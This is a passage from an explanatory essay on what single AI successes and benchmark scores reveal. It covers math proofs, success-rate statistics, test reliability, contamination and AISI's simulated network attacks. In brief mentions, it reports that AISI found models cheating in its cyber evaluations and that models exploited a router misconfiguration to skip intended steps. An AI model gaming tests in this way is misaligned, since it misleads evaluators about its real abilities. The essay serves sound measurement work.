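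A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. In September the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but the computer has not checked the argument that mathematicians would read to learn from the paper.

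The other 58% of the October results had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The true number of errors could be higher, because experts had had only four days to read hundreds of papers.

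Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. The release includes a claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so it fails if either is wrong.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Poor writing will slow the search for mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

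Costs are as hard to compare as numbers of attempts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. That estimate covers only the successful attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $10,800 per published result, and more if the failed attempts ran longer. The top of that range is close to the $10,000 that a solution cost on the Erdős test.

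The Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. By contrast, OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly all the October results from a single prompt, but it published its prompts for only ten of those results. Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

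Later in October, OpenAI announced three more solutions, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The result can't be counted as a success when calculating a success rate until outsiders can read the proof.

### Research outside mathematics

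Mathematics suits language models partly because a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train a model on its own mistakes. Other research rarely provides such clear feedback, and there is little data on how often models succeed at it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, which would have made an impressive demonstration by itself, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The agents could build experiments but did not produce research that specialists accepted, which is harder because it also requires building the experiments. Two projects are too few to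 estimate a success rate, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail both in a quarter of such studies.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic selected this example and gave no count of other attempts. The dispute also makes it unclear how much of the success belongs to the model. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude started from findings that other users might not have, so the case is weak evidence of what Claude could discover without them.

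### Software projects and average output

In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with the help of AI. This was a single project that he chose to write about. A port is also an unusually favourable task, because the old version shows what the new one should do, and Sumner knew the old version well.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that, across many developers, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A fast port is compatible with these figures. If people still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it, faster coding will increase releases by less than it increases coding activity. An average also hides the few projects that speed up enormously, which are the ones people hear about.

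These figures measure what developers produced with AI, not how often a model succeeded at a stated task. They can't show whether the models best at porting software are also best at other programming, but they do show that Sumner's 11 days are a poor guide to how much sooner a typical project will finish.

### Feats that people did not expect

People who trusted low success rates have repeatedly underestimated later progress. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years before the October release, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a grade-school arithmetic test. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad,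 enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal that year below 20%, on slightly stricter criteria, and that Tao had considered the problems too hard for AI only a month earlier.

The Erdős test result became outdated just as quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is 25%, less than two months after Astra scored 2.9%. The two figures aren't comparable as success rates, because the 17 include solutions by anybody, at any cost and after any number of attempts. But they show that the low score in September didn't mean nearly all these problems would remain unsolved for years.

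A low success rate poorly predicts what the next model will do, or what the same model will do with a larger budget. It measures one model under one set of conditions, and both change within months. A rising score on difficult problems is a better warning, and Astra's near-perfect result on Tier 4 came shortly before many solutions to open problems. The failed forecasts about the olympiad were people's predictions rather than test results, so they are evidence against the forecasters' judgment more than against success rates.

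The success rate still matters to the next user after a single feat. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics, which leaves open how often it will. At Astra's rate of 2.9%, a company that tried 4,000 similar problems could expect about 118 solutions, enough to announce two a week for more than a year, but a mathematician who brought the model one such problem would probably not get a solution.

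## What can a single success prove?

A single verified success proves that a model can do a task at least once under the conditions of that attempt. It gives little information about how often the model would succeed again, and even less if nobody knows how many attempts came before it.

### The attempts behind a success

Suppose a model succeeds at some task 5% of the time. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. With 50 attempts, it is 92%. Anyone who makes 50 attempts and publishes the best one will usually have a success to show, even though the model fails 95% of the time.

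Suppose another model succeeds 50% of the time. If a tester makes one attempt and reports the result either way, a success is ten times as likely from the better model. If the tester makes 50 attempts and reports only a success, the better model will almost certainly produce one, and the weaker model will do so 92% of the time. The reported success is then only 1.08 times as likely with the better model, so it barely helps a reader tell the two apart, although the output may look identical to a success from a single attempt.

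Developers sometimes disclose that they selected a demonstration from several attempts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an early model that continued whatever text a user gave it. GPT-2's best-known sample, like GPT-4's drawing four years later, featured unicorns. The researchers wrote the opening of a fictional news story about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 wrote the rest. OpenAI stated in the sample's label that it took ten tries.

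A model that wrote such a story only 7% of the time would still have about a 50% chance of producing at least one in ten tries. The label doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out how many of the ten tries were good. OpenAI estimated more generally that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do poorly on technical ones. The researchers also chose which prompts to show, which they called "some meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote, though they thought the samples were not too unrepresentative.

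Writers can easily omit such qualifications. A World Economic Forum article (2019) said that GPT-2 worked only about half the time, without mentioning that the figure applied to familiar topics.

Even without selection, one attempt is very little data. If a tester decides in advance to make one attempt and it succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a model with that success rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding on one attempt. Five successes in five attempts raise the lower end to 48%, and ten in ten raise it to 69%.

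These intervals are valid only if the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and reports them all. Someone who keeps trying until the model succeeds will eventually get a success from any model whose success rate is above zero. If they publish that success without the number of attempts, it shows only that the rate is not zero.

### At least once, or every time

Testers who make repeated attempts can summarise the results in two ways. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. With a success rate of 90% and eight attempts, at least one success is practically certain, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time. The chance of at least one success is the useful measure for a programmer who can discard seven bad drafts, while the chance of succeeding every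 time is more useful to a shop whose model answers eight customers once each.

An average success rate doesn't determine either figure when tasks differ. The two invented models below each succeed in 90% of all attempts at a set of ten tasks.

| Model | Success at least once in eight attempts | Success in all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Almost 100% of tasks | 43% of tasks |
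| Always succeeds on nine tasks, never on the tenth | 90% of tasks | 90% of tasks |

Retrying helps the first model but not the second, whose failures are at least predictable. A tester can tell the two apart only by running the same tasks several times. GPT-6 Astra's record on the Erdős problems was closer to the second model's, since nearly all its successes were on a few problems.

A model that answers the same question consistently may still get it wrong when somebody rewords it. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. Six language models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers kept only the pairs that a model had judged correctly, then paraphrased the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from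 outside the training data, models changed as many as 58% of their decisions. The experiment shows why success on one wording should not count as success on the question, though it dates from 2024 and newer models may be more consistent.

### What people infer from one answer

People often judge each other well from very little evidence. Somebody who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, and somebody who writes a good summary of a book has probably understood it. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI told Ananya that humans need understanding to generate the correct text. Her team found that GPT-4 and other models frequently failed to answer questions about text or images that AI had generated, so a model's ability to produce something is not reliable evidence that it understands it.

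*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such inferences. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, has no obvious connection to arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

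People generalised in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT could pick the first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also suggest that people react more to mistakes than to successes. Over 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one.

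These habits can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might correctly limit the first to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks each model equal numbers of questions on the subjects they trust it with, the first will be right every time and the second only two thirds of the time, even though the second can answer everything the first can.

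Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models' answers on 500 sampled pairs of questions with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. A model scored higher when people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about the ones it got wrong. When both counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.5, so people's expectations were not very accurate for any model.

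When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the lowest score, at 0.379, and Alpaca the highest, at 0.392. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%, so they were overconfident about both. The difference is small and may be partly sampling error, although scores fell fairly steadily from smaller to larger models.

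The evidence that people expect success on many questions that models get wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger models mislead them more. In one case, after Llama-2 (70B) correctly calculated an economic quantity, respondents became more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got that question wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

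Each respondent saw only one answer before revising an estimate, much like somebody who sees a single screenshot. Regular users see hundreds of answers and may learn where a model fails. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's habits to change as they get to know language models better, so a survey from 2024 may not describe how people judge them now.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people rely on the same shortcut. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can expose the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that only someone who understands a concept would answer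 correctly.

If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they could answer every keystone question about a concept correctly and still misunderstand it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were facades with nothing behind them. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

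The main experiment used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and a correct definition served as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it had to do three further tasks:

- To classify, the model decided whether an example fitted the concept. The published failure rate was 0.55, but this is on a scale where guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.
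- To generate, it wrote a new example that met certain conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
- To edit, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit, and again failed 40% of the time.

When Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, the model's performance on further examples improved only modestly. A few successes on closely related questions were still weak evidence that the model would answer the next one correctly.

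The study also tested whether the models held a wrong idea consistently or contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in under 2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model was also more consistent than its ordinary one. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and even then this kind of incoherence was not common to all of them.

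The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a serious problem for the claim that no human would show the same pattern, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They rely on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The post guesses that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time, and it accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

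The post also says that the scale makes the failure rates look larger, and halves all of them. Halving is right for classification, where guessing is correct half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues describe no such scaling for writing and editing examples, so the 40% figures should probably not be halved.

The gap between defining concepts and using them is an example of jaggedness, and it doesn't show that using a concept is unrelated to other abilities. Across the seven models, the published failure rates for classifying and generating correlate at about 0.83, or about 0.52 without Qwen2-VL, which had the highest failure rate on both.

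### What one success does prove

A verified success refutes the claim that a model can't do something. If someone says that no language model can disprove an open conjecture and a model then disproves one, the claim is false, however many attempts the model needed. People who dismiss a demonstration because it was selected often overlook that it still shows the model can do the task, even though it can't be used to estimate how often the model succeeds.

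A single success is evidence of an ability only if the model didn't get there by guessing, recalling a memorized answer or finding a way around the task. Guessing gets a question with four options right a quarter of the time, but it almost never produces a correct proof. Memorization is harder to rule out. Dziri's team found that when GPT-4 and older models multiplied numbers, the final answer could be right even when the intermediate steps were completely wrong. Models can also find a way around the task. According to its own summary, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

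Success at a long task is stronger evidence than success at a short one, because it needs many smaller successes. If a task has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of passing each one, it must pass each step about 96% of the time to complete the whole task 30% of the time. Raising the rate for each step to 98% would raise the rate for the whole task to 52%. A model with a low success rate on a long task may therefore do most of the parts reliably and need only a small improvement to finish much more often.

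A low success rate may also be good enough. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and a computer can check the answer for almost nothing, each success costs about $10 on average, which is cheap for a working program or a proof.

This argument depends on how good the check is. Suppose a model produces 5 correct answers and 95 wrong ones in 100 attempts, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The check will accept 5 correct answers and, on average, 4.75 wrong ones, so nearly half of what passes is wrong. A check that is good enough for a reliable model can therefore be too weak for one that rarely succeeds. The argument also requires that failures do no harm, which is true of a failed proof but not of a payment to the wrong account.

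### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tests of hacking ability illustrate how one success can prove that a model is able to do a task, and why it is still useful to count attempts. In a simulation named The Last Ones, a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten.

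In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. In December 2026, AISI released results for Zero Energy, a simulation with stronger defences and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-6 Astra completed it in every finished run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

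| Model | Simulation | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

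The first two intervals overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about 37% of the time. The rise from 30% to 60% by itself is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely.

For a company with a poorly defended network, the difference between 30% and 60% hardly matters, because an attacker with a 30% chance of success has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. However, the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off security alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert someone who would block the next one, so retrying would be less useful than this calculation suggests. AISI concluded that the model could attack small,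 weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out that Zero Energy has security controls that The Last Ones lacks. Its results are also far more consistent, and 12 successes in 12 attempts would be very unlikely from a model that usually failed. But every attempt was on the same small network. The results show that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network reliably, but it is only one example of a network of this kind. Ten runs on each of ten different networks would be much better evidence of how the model would do on a new one.

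Any flaw in the simulation would also affect all the runs. Help Net Security reports that an error in a router's settings let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first, which AISI had intended them to do. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulation had no security team to respond. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network. The results do prove that a model can take over this simulated network without human help. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so.

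### One failure is weak evidence too

If a model fails its only attempt, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. A single failure disproves the claim that a model never fails but proves little else. Vafa and colleagues found that people tend to react more strongly to mistakes, which could lead them to dismiss a useful model after one bad answer.

A model can also have an ability and fail repeatedly because of how researchers test it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can reach drastically different conclusions depending on whether they let a model answer freely or make it choose from a list. A model may also fail because it lacks the right software, as a good accountant would without access to the accounts.

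The token budget can matter just as much. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Someone who saw only the limited results might have thought that the model lacked an ability the sixth task required.

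Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, is another example. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so its skill with industrial equipment remained unknown.

Even after a hundred failed attempts, a single success with better equipment would show that the failures did not reflect a fixed limit.

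### How high the success rate has to be

The success rate a user needs depends on how much harm a failure does. If the user gains G from a success and loses L from a failure, using the model is worthwhile on average when the success rate is higher than L/(G + L). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 80% when the loss is four times the gain, and 99% when it is 99 times the gain. A writer who wants ideas for a title loses a few seconds on a bad one, so even 5% might be enough. A hospital that uses a model to calculate doses would need far more than 99%.

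METR, the research organisation behind Time Horizons, reports results at two such thresholds. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths of task at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI uses the same approach for hacking. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks were similar to AISI's own.

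The two horizons can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) halve each time the task length doubles.

| Time a person would need | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | 11% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |

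This model would have a 65% chance of completing a 32-hour task at least once in nine attempts, and one success would be enough for a striking demonstration. But a user who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could only give it tasks of up to an hour, and one who needed 99% could only give it tasks of a few minutes.

High thresholds are also expensive to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for each run of Zero Energy is $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000 for one simulated network.

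Rare successes can become reliable fairly quickly. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% time horizon for software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. In the invented example, two doublings would raise the 80% horizon from one hour to four, so models would go from completing a four-hour task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in about eight months. This assumes the trend continues, and AISI does not treat it as a prediction. Still, the trend gives someone planning a year ahead good reason to take a demonstration seriously, even if the current success rate is too low for practical use.

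## When is the systematic test at fault?

Flaws in a test can make its scores correlate weakly with other results, even when the underlying abilities are closely related. This can happen if the test is noisy, too easy or partly included in the models' training data. Researchers therefore need to know how well a test measures a capability before they can conclude that the capability is separate from others.

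### How noise weakens a correlation

Test reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement, and the rest is error. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) trace this error to random differences between a model's answers, the wording of the prompt, the choice of questions, and disagreement between graders.

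If the errors on two tests are independent, they don't change how the true scores move together, but they spread out the scores on each test. A correlation coefficient divides the joint movement by the spread, so it shrinks. Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities truly correlate at 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.57 (0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8)). Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports the same effect in people's scores on cognitive tasks.

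The formula also limits how much noise can explain. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between picture puzzles and standard benchmarks. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to that level, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.01, so at least one of them would be 0.1 or lower. The benchmark score was an average of eleven tests, so it is unlikely to be that noisy. The puzzle scores agreed with scores on another puzzle test, which suggests that they weren't mostly noise either.

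Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two tests by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If all of Epoch AI's benchmarks had a reliability of 0.9, the median correlation between them would rise from 0.73 to 0.81. This correction is risky when reliability is low or uncertain. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

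Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, had the same problem with two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn. The correction gave correlations above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 image categories. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. Dividing by a tiny reliability can produce almost any answer, so someone who suspects that noise is hiding a strong correlation needs better measurements.

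### Why one task is a poor measure

A demonstration is usually a single task, and single tasks tend to have low reliability. Suppose that real differences in drawing skill account for 20% of the variation in models' scores on one drawing. For every unit of real variance there are then four units of error variance. Averaging 20 comparable drawings divides the error by 20, from 4 to 0.2, so the reliability of the average is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one task and k is the number of tasks:

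reliability of k tasks = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table combines the two formulas, assuming that drawing skill and general capability truly correlate at 0.9 and that the measure of general capability has a reliability of 0.95.

| Number of drawings | Reliability | Observed correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

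The true relation between the two abilities is the same in every row. This is the main statistical reason one demonstration tracks other measures so poorly, and it applies even when nobody has picked the demonstration from many attempts.

The extra tasks have to differ from each other. Having a model draw a pelican on a bicycle twenty times would average out its luck, but not any advantage or handicap specific to that prompt. Truong and Koyejo give the extreme case of a benchmark of 1,000 copies of one easy question, whose results would be extremely consistent but nearly worthless.

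The 20% in this example is invented, but a researcher could estimate the real figure by correlating scores on one task with scores on a longer test of the same ability. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* describes the usual method of assuming a true correlation of 1 and solving Spearman's formula for the single task's reliability. If scores on one drawing correlated at 0.4 with a drawing test whose reliability was 0.8, the single drawing would have a reliability of 0.2 (0.4² / 0.8). The true correlation is usually somewhat below 1, so the method tends to underestimate the single task's reliability.

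### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real software problems and runs hidden tests on its solutions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models had often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones most likely to have faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

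Mathematics tests written by experts have also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Faulty questions affect a correlation in different ways. If a hidden test rejects every solution, all models lose the same number of points and their ranking doesn't change. A test that accepts only one of several correct solutions is worse, because it favors models that happen to choose that one or remember it from training.

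Testers can find many of these faults from the scores alone. If the models that do best on the rest of a benchmark tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, the answer key for that question may be wrong. Truong and Koyejo applied checks of this kind to nine benchmarks and report that up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty.

Checks that flag questions as faulty when they correlate weakly with the rest of a benchmark could hide unicorrelation. A sound question about an isolated capability would also correlate weakly. If a developer deleted every flagged question without reading it, the remaining ones would correlate more strongly and make the model's abilities look more unified than they are.

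### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Suppose five models would correctly answer 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of all possible questions of some kind, and a tester gives each model 100 of them. Choosing the questions at random adds some error, but the models differ so much that the test has a reliability of 0.91. For five newer models with true rates of 95% to 99%, the reliability falls to 0.41. The error is smaller near the maximum, but the differences between the models shrink much more. If two such tests measured abilities that correlate at 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.82 for the older models and 0.37 for the newer ones.

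*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes the same problem in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. The effect appeared in every attempt of a large replication project. But a task that affects nearly everyone to a similar degree is poorly suited to ranking people, and a mistake that every model makes is poorly suited to ranking models for the same reason.

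FrontierMath's hardest tier became saturated in little more than a year. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score was so near perfect that a much better model could have solved only about one more problem. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

A benchmark can also be saturated for the strongest models but still work for the rest. Truong and Koyejo give an example in which reliability is 0.92 overall but below 0.80 among the leading models, because the questions are too easy for them. Adding more easy questions hardly helps. In the simple model they use, a question gives the most information about a system that has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. 25 questions that a system answers correctly 99% of the time give about as much information as one question that it answers correctly half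 the time.

### Contamination

If a model's training data contain a test's questions, its score partly reflects memory. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to reproduce their statistical patterns. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

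Practice with a test's format can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't seen the exact questions. Zhang and colleagues found that giving all models the same practice made their rankings agree more across tests. Fodor cites experiments in which training models on the practice portion of some benchmarks doubled their scores on those benchmarks but lowered their scores on certain others.

Contamination can make the correlation between two tests too low or too high. If one developer's training data include one test and another developer's include the other, each model will do unusually well on the test in its data, and the two tests will correlate less than they should. If one developer's data include most public tests while another's include none, the first model will do better across those tests, and they will correlate more than they should. A strong correlation between old public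 benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared ability than an equally strong one between tests whose questions the models can't have seen.

### The harness

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices that can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, are an extreme example. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

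Both scores can be correct. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness doesn't depend on who made the model. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software around it. A table that put Astra's 99.9% beside other models' results on the standard harness would make Astra's lead look far too large.

Testing models with the same set-up can also favour one of them. Li and Ni tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Both models answered the same 2,365 questions with 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. Llama led by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two.

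The format of the examples caused Llama's drop. The drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation instead of placing them in the question. Averaging the two settings would have put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hidden the reversal. Only 16 of 270 comparisons of models on four benchmarks showed such a reversal, and most of those involved Llama-3.2-3B. But in a correlation study of only ten models, one model with a badly matched prompt can greatly affect the result.

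### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its name implies or its makers claim it measures. Truong and Koyejo use the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition, which requires that the ability exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A highly reliable test can still lack construct validity. For example, a benchmark could have a reliability of 0.95 because it consistently measures how much of the test each model saw in training.

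*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning, without a clear or agreed definition of them, and only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models.

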